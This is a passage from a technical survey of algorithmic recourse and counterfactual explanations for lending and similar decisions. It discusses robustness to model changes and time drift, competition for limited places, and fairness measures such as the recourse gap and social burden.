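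Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 7, which brings their income to 37 and their score to −0.3. The lender refuses them, even though their income rose by more than the advice required. They would need an income of 40 to be accepted again. A safety margin works only if it is small. Under the retry rule that Leemann and colleagues used, the fifth retry would take the applicant's income to 36.4, which is outside the accepted band.

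The test that Laugel and colleagues propose wouldn't detect this. The band between 34 and 36 connects to the region where debt is 5 or less, so one correctly accepted borrower with an income of 35 and a debt of 3 is enough to justify every point in the band.

Applicants with similar finances can also get opposite advice. A second applicant has an income of 29 and a debt of 9. The nearest accepted point is a debt of 5 with the same income, so the advice is to pay off 4. The first applicant, who has $1,000 more of each, is advised to earn 4 more and leave the debt alone. For someone exactly between them, both routes have a length of 4.5. As Freiesleben notes, the nearest counterfactual need not be unique. A small error in a recorded income could therefore switch the advice from one route to the other.

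The distance itself is much more stable. It can't differ between two people by more than the distance between their records, because either could first move to the other's position and continue from there. In the example, both applicants are at a distance of 4. This is reassuring for an auditor who only needs the number, as long as a thousand dollars of income and a thousand dollars of debt are equally hard to change. If getting a raise is much harder than repaying debt, the two applicants face very different tasks even though their distances are the same.

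### Monotonic models

A lender can prevent some of these problems by making the model monotonic, meaning that if everything else stays the same, the score never falls when income rises and never rises when debt rises. Common gradient boosting software can impose these constraints during training. The example becomes monotonic if the two negative scores in the 32-to-34 column change to −0.5 and −0.3, and the two in the 36-to-40 column change to 0.1 and 0.2.

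With a constraint on direction, a raise of 7 keeps the applicant accepted, and a raise of 2 leaves their score unchanged instead of lowering it. Such a constraint would also have prevented the advice to make one more late payment, which came from a linear model with a weight of the wrong sign.

There are also no isolated pockets of accepted records if the model is monotonic in every feature and the features can vary independently. From any accepted record, we can improve one feature at a time until we reach the best possible record, and the score never falls on the way. All accepted records are therefore connected through the best one, so a single real person whom the model correctly accepts is enough to justify them all. Accepted records can still be far from anyone in the data. The model that accepts any record whose second feature is above 6 is monotonic, but the nearest records it accepts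 lie in a corner with no data.

The two neighbours still get opposite advice under the monotonic version, because their nearest accepted points are the same as before. Some features, such as the length of a loan or the number of credit cards, also have no obvious direction. Monotonicity protects people only when nothing else gets worse. An applicant with an income of 30 who has paid their debt down to 5 has a score of 0.1. If they then get a raise of 2 and borrow another 1, their score falls to −0.3, and the lender refuses them.

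## When the boundary moves before the person returns

Premise 6 is that the boundary stays where it is until the person comes back. Acting on advice can take months or years, and the lender may change its threshold or its model in the meantime. The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, so a person who reaches it could still be rejected if the boundary has moved even slightly against them.

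Suppose the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 follows the L2 advice, earning 2 more and paying off 4. Their score is now 0, which was the lender's threshold when they first applied. If the lender has meanwhile raised the threshold to 0.1, it refuses them again. From the starting point, the distance to the new boundary is 0.6 / 0.1118 = 5.37 instead of 4.47, so the L2 advice would have been to earn 2.4 more and pay off 4.8.

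For a linear model whose features everyone can change freely, the higher threshold adds the same 0.89 to every refused person's distance. This keeps the applicants in the same order but changes the ratios between their distances. The applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 10 used to be a fifth as far from the boundary as the first applicant, and is now a third as far.

New weights can also change which applicant is closer to the boundary. Another applicant, with an income of 20 and a debt of 4, has a score of −0.4, so they start out closer than the first applicant. If retraining changes the weights to 0.06 for income and −0.09 for debt, this applicant's score becomes −0.16 and the first applicant's becomes −0.10, so the first applicant is now closer.

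### Retraining

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe the case where someone does everything the advice asked and a retrained model turns them down anyway. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, try to prevent this with a method called ROAR, which looks for a record that would earn acceptance even after an unfavourable change in the model:

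minimise over x″ the largest value, over all δ in Δ, of loss(x″; w + δ) + λ × cost(x, x″)

Here δ is a change in the weights w, and Δ is the set of changes that the lender considers plausible. The loss is high when the changed model would refuse x″. The search goes like this:

1. Start from the person's own record.
2. Find the change in Δ that is worst for the current record.
3. Move the record a small step that reduces the loss under those worst weights plus the cost.
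4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective settles.

Suppose each weight in the loan formula could move by up to 0.01. The worst case for the applicant is an income weight of 0.04 and a debt weight of −0.11. Under those weights, the old nearest counterfactual, an income of 32 and a debt of 6, scores −0.38. To be sure of acceptance, the applicant would have to earn 2.63 more than now and pay off 7.23 of debt. The L2 length of that change is 7.69, 72% more than the original 4.47.

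Upadhyay and her co-authors tested ROAR on three pairs of datasets. For each pair, they computed advice from a model trained on the first dataset and checked it against a model trained on the second. One pair was the German credit data before and after its coding errors were corrected. Another was earlier and later loans to small businesses in California, and the third was student records from two Portuguese schools. The table compares ROAR with Ustun and colleagues' integer programme for logistic regressions, with costs measured as L1 distances.

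| Change in the data | Integer programme: still valid | Cost | ROAR: still valid | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected records | 53% | 0.85 | 94% | 3.13 |
| Later loans | 16% | 1.50 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Another school | 43% | 5.29 | 67% | 10.88 |

The integer programme's advice had worked for everyone under the first model. ROAR's advice stayed valid much more often after the model changed, but it required two to almost four times as much change. The extra distance helps only if it is in a direction that also moves the person towards a favourable decision under the new model. On the business loans, Wachter's gradient search recommended changes with an average length of 3.57, longer than ROAR's, and only 31% of them stayed valid.

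Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra effort. At 95% confidence, one term of that limit alone is 1.22 times the greatest distance between any two possible records, so the measurements of extra effort are more informative.

For non-linear models, ROAR first uses LIME to approximate the model near the person with a straight line. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian Recourse*, object that advice that is safe for this line may be unsafe for the model itself. Even before the model changed, only 78% of ROAR's recommendations for a neural network worked on the corrected credit data. Instead of fitting a line, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues sample records around a nearby point on the boundary and look for a change that makes acceptance much more likely than refusal, even if those samples shift unfavourably.

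### What safety costs

These methods are hard to compare because each research team chose its own model changes to test against. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested them against the same eight kinds of change, including retraining on resampled data, flipping some labels and switching to a different network design. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network.

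The table gives results for the FICO data on home-equity borrowers. The middle column is the share of requests that led to a recommendation that worked both at first and after the model changed, averaged over all the changed models. Distance is the average change per feature, divided by the feature's MAD.

| Method | Still valid | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's gradient search | 52% | 0.435 |
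| Robust Bayesian recourse | 65% | 0.487 |
| ROAR with LIME | 86% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | 94% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.367 |

Wachter's search is not designed to be robust, and its 52% is about what you would expect if the boundary were equally likely to move towards or away from a person. RobX moves the recommended record towards real accepted cases until small random changes to it rarely affect the decision. Its balanced setting removes almost all the risk but requires 2.2 times the distance. The strict setting increases the distance by another 43%, with no measurable benefit on this dataset.

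APΔS recommends the shortest changes in the table, but it protects only against small random changes to a network's weights. On a dataset about breast tumours, 94% of its recommendations remained valid after changes of that kind, but only 11% did when the researchers trained the same network on the same data from a different random start. Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. So even if a recommendation is guaranteed against small weight changes, an applicant has little assurance that it will remain valid when the lender retrains.

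The experiments treated every feature as changeable. With realistic limits on what people can change, some of these larger changes would be impossible, and reaching a point that stays on the favorable side after the boundary moves could require more effort or be impossible.

The size of the safety margin is partly the person's choice. Someone who can reapply next month may prefer the smallest change that would reverse the decision today, while someone about to spend two years on a degree may want a larger margin in case the boundary moves. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the margin with one number, the lowest acceptable average probability of acceptance across a collection of models. The lender can change that number for each request without retraining the method.

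### The passage of time

Even if the lender doesn't change its model, the applicant can drift away from the boundary. Suppose rising living costs add $500 a year to their debt. If they take three years to earn 2 more and pay off 4, they return owing 7.5 instead of 6, with a score of −0.15. Aiming for a score 0.1 above the boundary would have offset two years of the added debt.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that no fixed margin is large enough for every combination of trend and delay. Without trends, the best advice for a group of similar people remains the best later. Even then, exact advice for an individual is possible only if nothing random happens to them before they return.

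Coming back for new advice may not help. De Toni and his co-authors imagine Alice, who spends years getting a degree because the lender recommended it. If she then learns that she also has to raise her income by 10%, that will take time too, and the requirement may change again before she meets it.

A time-aware method forecasts the range of records a person might have at a chosen date and looks for an action that works across that range. Its developers compared it with existing robust methods on three datasets to which they had added simulated trends. On the loan data, advice from a robust method that ignores causes and time was valid for 92% of people at time step 50, the last step in the data used for fitting, but for only 46% at step 60 and 13% at step 100. The figures for the time-aware method were 82%, 89% and 72%, although the last varied a lot between runs. The time-aware method recommended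 changing income, the feature with a trend, while the other methods did not.

But the time-aware method needs a good forecast. On reoffending data, it underestimated the trend, and by step 100 one of the older methods was ahead, at 87% against 78%. De Toni and colleagues had to simulate the trends because banks rarely publish records of people who reapply, so their results don't show how quickly advice goes out of date in real lending.

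### Many applicants, few places

A lender with a fixed sum to lend can't accept everyone who reaches a certain score. Suppose it has three loans and six applicants, with scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. It accepts the top three, so the threshold is 0. The other three then raise their scores to exactly 0. If all six apply for the next three loans under the same scoring formula, four people are tied for the last loan, and a random draw gives each a one-in-four chance.

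If all three had aimed for 0.1, they would have pushed out the person at 0, and each would have had a one-in-three chance of a loan. If only one of the three had aimed for 0.1, that one would have been certain of a loan. How far someone has to move therefore depends on what the others do, and a distance calculated from one person's record and today's boundary can't reflect that.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) uses four real datasets and two synthetic ones to study what happens when the scoring model stays fixed but the decision-maker resets the threshold after people have acted. People who were told to reach the old threshold put in effort but barely improved their chances compared with doing nothing.

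Higher target scores work better but require people to change more. Jabbari's algorithm chooses who should act and what score each of them should aim for, within a limit on how much anyone has to change. On income data from California, raising that limit from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of initially refused people who were later accepted from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort (L2 cost) from 0.05 to 1.11. At the higher limit, a single target score for everyone did about as well with an effort of 0.61.

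Advice cannot increase the number of places. If there are places for 40 of every 100 people, at most 40 of the 60 initially refused can get in, and only if they displace everyone accepted before. Part of each person's effort cancels out someone else's. On German credit data, 20.9% of refused people were accepted when half of those with advice acted on it. When all of them did, the effort doubled but the share rose only to 31.2%.

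A decision-maker can avoid some of this waste by advising fewer people. On one synthetic dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of just the people the algorithm selected, raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223 but the share accepted only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But if only the selected people are advised, someone has to tell the rest that it isn't worth trying, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recourse is owed to each person.

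In lending, successful applicants usually leave and new ones arrive. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated 50 rounds, each with ten places and eight to twelve newcomers. They measured what share of the people who reached the previous round's threshold then got a place. This share was close to zero when at least about half of people acted, those who acted hit the threshold exactly, and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. In some other simulations the threshold fell, so people did more than they needed to. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) builds on this kind of simulation and looks for recommendations that secure a place within a stated number of rounds.

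Even where places aren't limited, advice can stop working once many people follow it and the model is retrained. If thousands of programmers pad their GitHub profiles, the profile stops predicting skill and the retrained model no longer uses it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* with a model that predicts first-year college grades. After they refitted the model on data that included people who had followed the advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for nearest counterfactuals and for causal recourse aimed only at acceptance. Acceptance rates held up in every test when the advice targeted improvement and so changed only causes of the outcome.

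Recourse can still fail after the model is refitted, even if it recommends changing only features that cause the outcome. In one theoretical example, 55% of people who already have a degree are qualified. The model refuses applicants who have neither a degree nor an active GitHub profile, and they are advised to get a degree. Only 18% of those who do so would be qualified afterwards, because most lack a drive to work independently that the degree doesn't supply. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, the refitted model refuses everyone with a degree and an active profile, including people the original model accepted.

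### A promise to accept

The lender could instead commit to the old boundary. According to Ferrario and Loi, Wachter and colleagues suggested that organisations could agree by contract to give people the outcome they want if they meet the stated terms within a certain period.

The best reason for such a promise is that it puts the risk of a model change on the lender, which decides when to retrain and knows far more than the applicant about what is coming. The applicant then pays off $4,000, rather than the $7,230 that robust advice would require to guard against a change the lender may never make.

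A promise also makes advice usable for planning. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that recourse can depend on whether the earlier decision is a stable guide for planning. For that reason, König and colleagues argued in their earlier work on improvement that a recommendation should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date. While the recommendation is valid, today's distance to the boundary is the distance the person has to cover, as long as their other features don't change.

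However, a promise can commit the lender to bad loans. Suppose a recession lowers the constant in the loan formula from −1 to −2. The repayment probability for an applicant who reaches an income of 32 and a debt of 6 then falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Ferrario and Loi argue that if all lenders honoured every such promise in a sudden downturn, the financial system could collapse, and then nobody would get credit. The loan may also do little good for a borrower who is likely to default.

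They suggest that lenders state the limits of a promise when they make it. The promise could expire on a set date, or lapse if a public economic index moves by more than a stated amount. A bank could also give odds, for example that it expects to keep its promise in 90% of cases under normal conditions and in 70% under specified bad conditions. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend telling people their percentage chance of success if they make the changes by a given date. Odds are less useful than a firm promise to someone who can make only one attempt, but they help that person decide whether to try.

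Ferrario and Loi also propose adding past recommendations to the training data, labelled with the promised outcome, so that a retrained model will tend to approve people who follow them. This seems a poor way to keep a promise, because the labels are the old model's predictions about people who haven't repaid anything yet, and the new model may learn to accept similar applicants to whom the lender promised nothing. A lender could instead keep a list of its promises and overrule the model when someone on the list comes back.

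An expiry date and a published escape clause deal with most of the danger in ordinary lending, where one person's loan rarely rules out another's. They don't help when the number of places is fixed. The lender with three loans and six applicants would need six loans to keep its promise to all three people it refused and still lend to the three it accepted.

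## Comparing groups by their distance

A regulator may care less about one applicant's distance than about whether, for example, refused women are farther from acceptance than refused men. Distance might be good enough for this comparison even if it measures each person's effort inaccurately, unless the errors tend to be larger in one group than in the other.

The usual measure is the recourse gap, the difference between two groups in the average effort their rejected members would need to reverse the decision. If rejected women are $9,000 from acceptance on average and rejected men are $6,000 from it, the gap is $3,000. Gupta and colleagues, who introduced the recourse gap, measure effort by distance to the decision boundary. They look for the most accurate classifier whose gap is no larger than a chosen limit.

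### Equal acceptance, unequal distance

Research on fairness in machine learning mostly compares the decisions each group receives. Demographic parity requires a model to accept the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to accept the same share of each group's qualified members, such as the people who would repay a loan. A model can meet both requirements and still leave a large recourse gap between groups.

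*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups that differ only in how spread out their incomes are. Both groups' incomes follow a bell curve centred on the lender's threshold, but the standard deviation is twice as large in one group. Everyone above the threshold is creditworthy and nobody below it is. The model accepts half of each group and makes no mistakes. The people below the threshold fall short of it by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000, refused people need about $8,000 more income on average in one group and $16,000 in the other.

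Two people with the same income need the same raise here, whichever group they belong to. The gap between the groups comes entirely from their different incomes, so whether it is unfair depends on why the incomes differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider it a violation of equal opportunity if people in one group have to work harder than similar people in another to reach the same goal.

Conversely, Sharma and Paydarfar point out that men and women could be equally far from the boundary on average while the model makes more mistakes about one group. Closing the gap in distance therefore doesn't guarantee closing the gap in error rates, or vice versa.

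Hiding group membership from the model doesn't help much either. Ustun and colleagues found that the effort needed for recourse differed between men and women on German credit data even though their model ignored gender. The loan formula also ignores gender, but men's and women's distances would differ under it if their incomes or debts differed. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, removing group membership from a linear classifier's inputs widened the distance gap on two datasets (from 0.96 to 0.99 and from 1.18 to 1.61) and narrowed it on a third (from 0.65 to 0.56).

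### Training a model to close the gap

Gupta and colleagues add the gap to what a support vector machine minimises during training:

minimise ½‖w‖² + ν × Σεᵢ + λ × E such that −E ≤ u ≤ E

The first term favours a wide margin. Each εᵢ is how far person i falls short of the full margin on the correct side of the boundary. u is the difference between the two groups' average distances, and E is the upper limit on that gap. A larger λ puts more weight on narrowing the gap and less on accuracy.

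The difficulty is that u covers only refused people, and nobody knows who they are until the classifier exists. Gupta and colleagues therefore go round in a loop:

1. Train an ordinary support vector machine and note whom it refuses.
2. Train again with the gap in the objective, calculating u for those people.
3. Note whom the new classifier refuses, and repeat step 2 with them.

One method for models whose internals aren't accessible estimates distances with LIME, then retrains the model with different weights on the training cases. Accepted people keep a weight of 1. Each refused person's weight is the shortest distance among refused people divided by that person's own distance. Three refused people at distances of 1, 2 and 4 would get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Retraining penalizes the model less for accepting low-weight people, so the boundary tends to move towards those who were farthest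 away.

This weighting formula doesn't use group membership, so it narrows the gap only if the worse-off group has more of the distant people. It also gives low weights to people whom the model refused by mistake, so their records, which are evidence for accepting similar people, have less influence on the retrained model.

The table shows how much the average gap shrank with the modified support vector machine. A polynomial kernel allows a curved boundary.

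| Data and groups | Linear, training | Linear, test | Polynomial, training | Polynomial, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit, men and women | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit cards, married people and others | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| Criminal defendants, men and women | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Borrowers, under 35 and older | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. But the gap between groups shrank far less for new people than for those in the training data, except on the credit-card data with a polynomial kernel. The credit-card sample had 5,000 people, while the others had only 1,000, including 200 for testing. With so few refused people in each group, a classifier can equalise the averages in the training data without narrowing the gap much for new people.

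Reweighting reduced the gap on test data by 42% to 99% for random forests, 52% to 100% for logistic regression, and 14% to 95% for AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers. Some of these figures are hard to believe. For logistic regression on the borrower data, the gap shrank by 20% in training but 100% in testing, and a method should not do better on people it has never seen. Small samples probably explain much of this. Reweighting also lowered accuracy by about 7% on some datasets.

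All the support vector machine experiments used a difficulty factor of 1 for every feature, including all 402 features in the defendant data, even those a defendant could not change. For the polynomial kernel, the distances are also measured in the lifted space, so halving a gap there does not necessarily halve it in dollars.

### The gap in a neural network

FaiR-N, the network by Sharma and Paydarfar that uses the difference between its two raw outputs as a distance, has three terms in its training objective:

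prediction error + λ_F × gap + λ_R / average distance of everyone

The last term increases distances in general, so small changes to a record are less likely to alter the decision. The results are reported as a fairness index, e^(−gap), which is 1 when there is no gap. The table compares an ordinary network with FaiR-N on test data. Its last column shows the difference between the groups in the share of qualified people the model accepts.

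| Data and groups | Accuracy | Fairness index | Difference in qualified people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (US census), men and women | 0.821 → 0.808 | 0.50 → 0.97 | 0.40 → 0.05 |
| German credit, over 25 and younger | 0.767 → 0.750 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.12 → 0.05 |
| Medical survey, white and non-white | 0.848 → 0.838 | 0.73 → 0.95 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

The Adult result is impressive given that accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The German data had almost no gap to begin with. In the medical survey, the "favourable" prediction is that a patient will need at least ten visits. That prediction might bring extra care, but few patients would want to work towards needing that many visits.

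A network could improve the index without moving the boundary by shrinking its raw outputs, since their scale is arbitrary. But on the Adult data, the separate genetic search mentioned earlier found a gap between men and women of 0.68 for the ordinary network and 0.06 for FaiR-N, so the boundary had moved.

That doesn't show that the network estimates distance well, though. Sharma and Paydarfar also ran the search on four methods that aim to equalise error rates and never calculate a distance. Those methods left gaps of 0.16 to 0.23, removing at least two-thirds of the original gap. The gap can therefore fall a lot without any estimate of distance.

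### The same distance from different circumstances

Suppose a method closes the gap in average distance, so that refused members of both groups need another $10,000 of income on average. If the groups' average incomes differ, that raise may be much harder for one group to get.

Suppose incomes average $40,000 in one group and $25,000 in another, with a standard deviation of $10,000 in both. One person in each group earns $30,000 and needs to earn $40,000. The raise would take the person in the richer group from the 16th percentile of that group to the 50th, and the person in the poorer group from the 69th to the 93rd. The second person has to out-earn nearly everyone who started from similar circumstances. Ustun and colleagues' percentile measure would not show this difference, because it ranks people within the whole population.

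Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) base their approach on this kind of comparison in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. They use John Roemer's proposal to group people by circumstances outside their control and compare each person only with others in the same group. They also track applicants over time, which isn't possible with a single measurement of distance.

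In their simulation, 1,000 people compete for 100 places in each of 20 rounds, and 100 newcomers join every round. The strongest applicants are alike in both groups, but the weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group start up to three standard deviations lower than those in the advantaged group. The two groups' acceptance rates were nearly equal. With the largest difference in starting points, disadvantaged people who eventually got a place had improved their records 1.64 times as much as advantaged people who did, and had taken about 1.6 rounds longer to get one.

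Bell and colleagues then doubled the average improvement that disadvantaged people made in each round. They now got their places at about the same time as the advantaged group, but still had to improve 1.6 times as much in total. The longer a person takes, the more newcomers they compete with and the more likely the boundary is to move.

One remedy is to reserve places for each group in proportion to its size. This cut the delay to 0.04 rounds and the ratio of total improvement to 1.21 at the largest difference in starting points, with equal improvement per round. However, some people then get places with lower scores than others who don't.

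Bell and colleagues also tried Gupta's method. In one experiment, the boundary gradually rotated until people had to make their records worse to be accepted. The penalty on the gap doesn't prevent this because it depends only on how far people are from the boundary, not the direction they must move to cross it.

### Causal versions of the gap

A distance gap also leaves out the side effects of changing a feature. If one group tends to use extra income to pay off debt and another has to spend it on rent, the two groups need different raises to make up the same shortfall. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace each person's distance with the causal cost of recourse, which accounts for these effects, and define the causal gap as the difference between the groups' average costs.

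They also propose a stricter test for individuals. It compares the effort a refused person needs to reverse the decision with the effort they would have needed if they had belonged to another group and their unrecorded circumstances had been the same. Recourse is fair to individuals if the two are equal for everyone.

An adaptation of their example shows why comparing group averages isn't enough. Everyone has a hidden coin. In one group, people whose coin shows heads get a good record, and in the other group, people whose coin shows tails do. The model accepts only people with good records, so it refuses half of each group. Everyone refused is equally far from acceptance, so the gap between the groups' average distances is zero. Yet every refused person would have been accepted if they had belonged to the other group.

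Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested Gupta's method on simulated data with known causal relationships. The table compares Gupta's method with an ordinary support vector machine on two datasets whose features affect each other. They used a linear kernel for the first dataset and a polynomial kernel for the second.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Distance gap | Causal gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear causes, ordinary | 89.5% | 1.18 | 0.44 |
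| Linear causes, Gupta's method | 66.8% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Non-linear causes, ordinary | 90.6% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Non-linear causes, Gupta's method | 90.3% | 0.37 | 0.02 |

On the first dataset, both gaps shrank, but accuracy fell much more than the 1% that Gupta and colleagues reported on their own data. On the second, the distance gap grew about ninefold while the causal gap barely changed. An auditor who saw only the distances would conclude that recourse had become much less fair.

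Using only features that group membership doesn't affect guarantees fairness to individuals. On the data with linear causes, this lowered accuracy to 67.4%. Adding the unrecorded terms from the causal equations restored it to 89.6% and still treated individuals fairly, but the causal gap between the groups was 0.70, larger than under the ordinary model. Only the designer of a simulation knows those terms exactly. The guarantee also assumes that a person could take the same actions with the same effort in either group, so it fails if, for example, the law bars one group from certain jobs.

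The recourse available to one person can differ greatly depending on their group. In a case study on the Adult data, von Kügelgen and colleagues estimated what a refused person's recourse would have been with a different sex, age or nationality. As a young married man from the US, the person could have gone to professional school, at a cost of 6.2. As a young married man from another country, he would have had to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 64.2. These estimates illustrate how poorly an average may describe one person's recourse, though they depend on an assumed causal graph.

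If a gap comes from unequal circumstances, changing the model may be the wrong remedy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that subsidies or tax breaks for the worse-off group could deal with the cause more directly.

### What an average hides

Causal tests of fairness need strong assumptions. In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues (2023) consider causal tests at the individual level impractical for this reason. They use ordinary measures of effort, but compare groups on more than the average.

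In one example, a company's model has turned down ten employees for promotion, five of each of two races. The average cost of recourse is 2 for race 0 and 2.2 for race 1, so recourse seems slightly unfair to race 1. But one person with a cost of 6 raises race 1's average. If a cost above 2 is unrealistic, perhaps because it would take too long, then 80% of the employees of race 1 can get promoted and only 60% of those of race 0 can, so recourse is unfair to race 0.

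The conclusion also depends on the limit. At a limit of 3, all of race 0 and 80% of race 1 can get promoted, which reverses the conclusion again. Kavouras and colleagues therefore propose comparing the groups at every limit and taking the largest difference, here 20 percentage points. They pair this with a standard statistical test. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference would have to be about 86 points with five people in each group, or about 9 points with 500 in each.

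"Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups" also considers what a single action would do for a whole group. Two groups may have identical costs but need different things, for example if one has to win more valuable contracts and the other has to work more efficiently. In the paper's illustration, a productivity training programme would get two-thirds of one group promoted and nobody in the other. This comparison doesn't require putting a cost on the programme, so it avoids the arguments over scales and units. The paper's software, FACTS, searches for subgroups in which these differences are large, such as people from the US with at least nine years of education.

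The average effort needed for recourse also leaves out people who have no recourse. In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill (2025) trained a classifier on simulated mortgage applications to make this effort equal for men and women, and the remaining gap was only 0.011. But the share of refused applicants with any recourse was still lower for women than for men, by 24% among those who deserved a mortgage and by 30% among those who didn't.

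Training a model to equalize the effort of recourse between groups can make access to recourse more unequal. On law-school data, the gap between Black and white applicants in the share of refused people with recourse was 51 percentage points under ordinary training and 93 points under equal-effort training. In some runs, nobody in one group had recourse, so there was no average effort to compare.

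Boxer and Neill instead give everyone a burden between 0 and 1. Accepted people have a burden of 0 and people without recourse have a burden of 1. For anyone else, with a cost of c, the burden is

(e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^(c/λ) + 1)

With λ = 0.1, the value used in the paper, an effort of 0.05 gives a burden of 0.24, an effort of 0.1 gives 0.46 and an effort of 0.3 gives 0.91. The classifier is trained to reduce this burden overall, and also to reduce any part of it that a person would not have had if they belonged to the other group. On the law-school data, every refused person then had recourse, and the gap in average effort between the groups was 0.018, compared with 0.298 under ordinary training.

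The balanced error rate, which gives equal weight to wrong refusals and wrong acceptances, rose from 0.414 to 0.450. A coin toss would score 0.5, so both classifiers were poor. On the mortgage data, all the classifiers did slightly worse than a coin toss. It is not yet known how much accuracy a lender with a good model would lose by using the method.

### How many people bear the cost

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and a lender refuses 100 people in the first group and 500 in the second. In both groups, the refused people are $4,000 short of acceptance on average. The recourse gap, which is the difference between these averages, is zero, although five times as many people in the second group have to make up a shortfall.

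Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, correct for this by averaging over the whole group. Accepted people have a cost of zero, so

expected cost = average cost among refused people × share of the group refused

In the example, the expected cost is $400 per person in the first group and $2,000 in the second.

The training formulas in both earlier methods already come close to this, and neither quite matches the definition it is meant to implement. FaiR-N's formula counts accepted people as having a distance of zero. Gupta and colleagues define the gap by dividing by the number of refused people, but their formula for the support vector machine divides by the size of the whole group.

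Barrainkua and colleagues then narrow the question to people who should not have to do anything. A group's social burden, a term they take from earlier work on strategic behaviour, is the average cost that its qualified members bear because of wrong refusals:

social burden = average cost among qualified people refused × share of qualified people refused

The proof splits the average distance over all qualified people into the contributions of those accepted and those refused, and the accepted contribute zero. Social burden therefore depends on both how many qualified people are refused and how far they are from acceptance, so equality of opportunity isn't enough to equalize it. If a lender wrongly refuses 20% of the qualified people in each group, but those refused are $2,000 from acceptance in one group and $5,000 in the other, the social burdens are $400 and $1,000.

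Their training method, MISOB, raises the weight of qualified people who are hard to accept under the current model. If bᵢ is person i's burden and N is the number of people, the weight is

1 + α × N × bᵢ / (total burden)

With α = 0.3 and four people whose burdens are 0, 0, 2 and 6, the weights are 1, 1, 1.3 and 1.9. Gupta's reweighting would instead give the last person a low weight for being far from the boundary. MISOB doesn't need group labels, so an auditor can later compare any groups, including combinations such as race and gender, without retraining the model.

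Social burden is hard to use in lending because calculating it requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and the lender never sees them repay or default. Barrainkua and colleagues could calculate it because their datasets record an outcome for everyone. They also still measure effort by L2 distance, so the problems of scale remain.

### Closing a gap by making people worse off

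A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group moves closer to acceptance or because the better-off group moves farther away. Sharma and Paydarfar describe both possibilities, and either one improves their objective. Gupta and colleagues report how much the gap shrank but not how each group's average changed, so their results don't show which occurred.

There is clear evidence that a method for equalising error rates can do harm. Barrainkua and colleagues applied a standard correction for equality of opportunity to a neural network on the Adult data. The table shows the results for men and women, with costs calculated using Wachter's gradient search. For each measure, the worse-off group is whichever gender did worse on it.

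| Training | Accuracy | Qualified people accepted, worse-off group | Social burden, worse-off group | Gap in social burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 32% | 1.29 | 0.04 |
| Corrected for equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0% | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| MISOB | 0.82 | 55% | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The correction made the acceptance rates of qualified men and women equal, but both rates were zero. MISOB, by contrast, lowered the social burden on both groups, although it widened the gap between them from 0.04 to 0.21. The better-off group's burden fell from about 1.25 to 0.58. An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose the ordinary model, even though it places a heavier burden on both men and women.

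Barrainkua and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the burden of the worst-off group along with the gap between groups. However, their weighting sometimes reduced accuracy when α was above 0.5.

Another problem with the original recourse gap is that the average distance of a group's refused members can fall simply because the model refuses more people. Suppose a lender refuses two members of a group of ten, at distances of 4 and 8, for an average of 6. Retraining then moves the boundary against the group by 1, which puts those two people at 5 and 9. Four others, previously accepted by a margin of 0.5, are now refused at a distance of 0.5 each. The average distance is now 16/6, or about 2.7. If the other group's average stayed at 2.7 throughout, the gap has disappeared, even though the retraining made six people worse off and helped nobody.

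Averaging over all ten members avoids this error. That average rises from 1.2 to 1.6, because a new refusal or a longer distance can only add to the total. Averaging over all members also avoids the opposite error. When a lender accepts the refused people closest to the boundary, the average distance among those still refused rises, so recourse appears to have become harder for the group.

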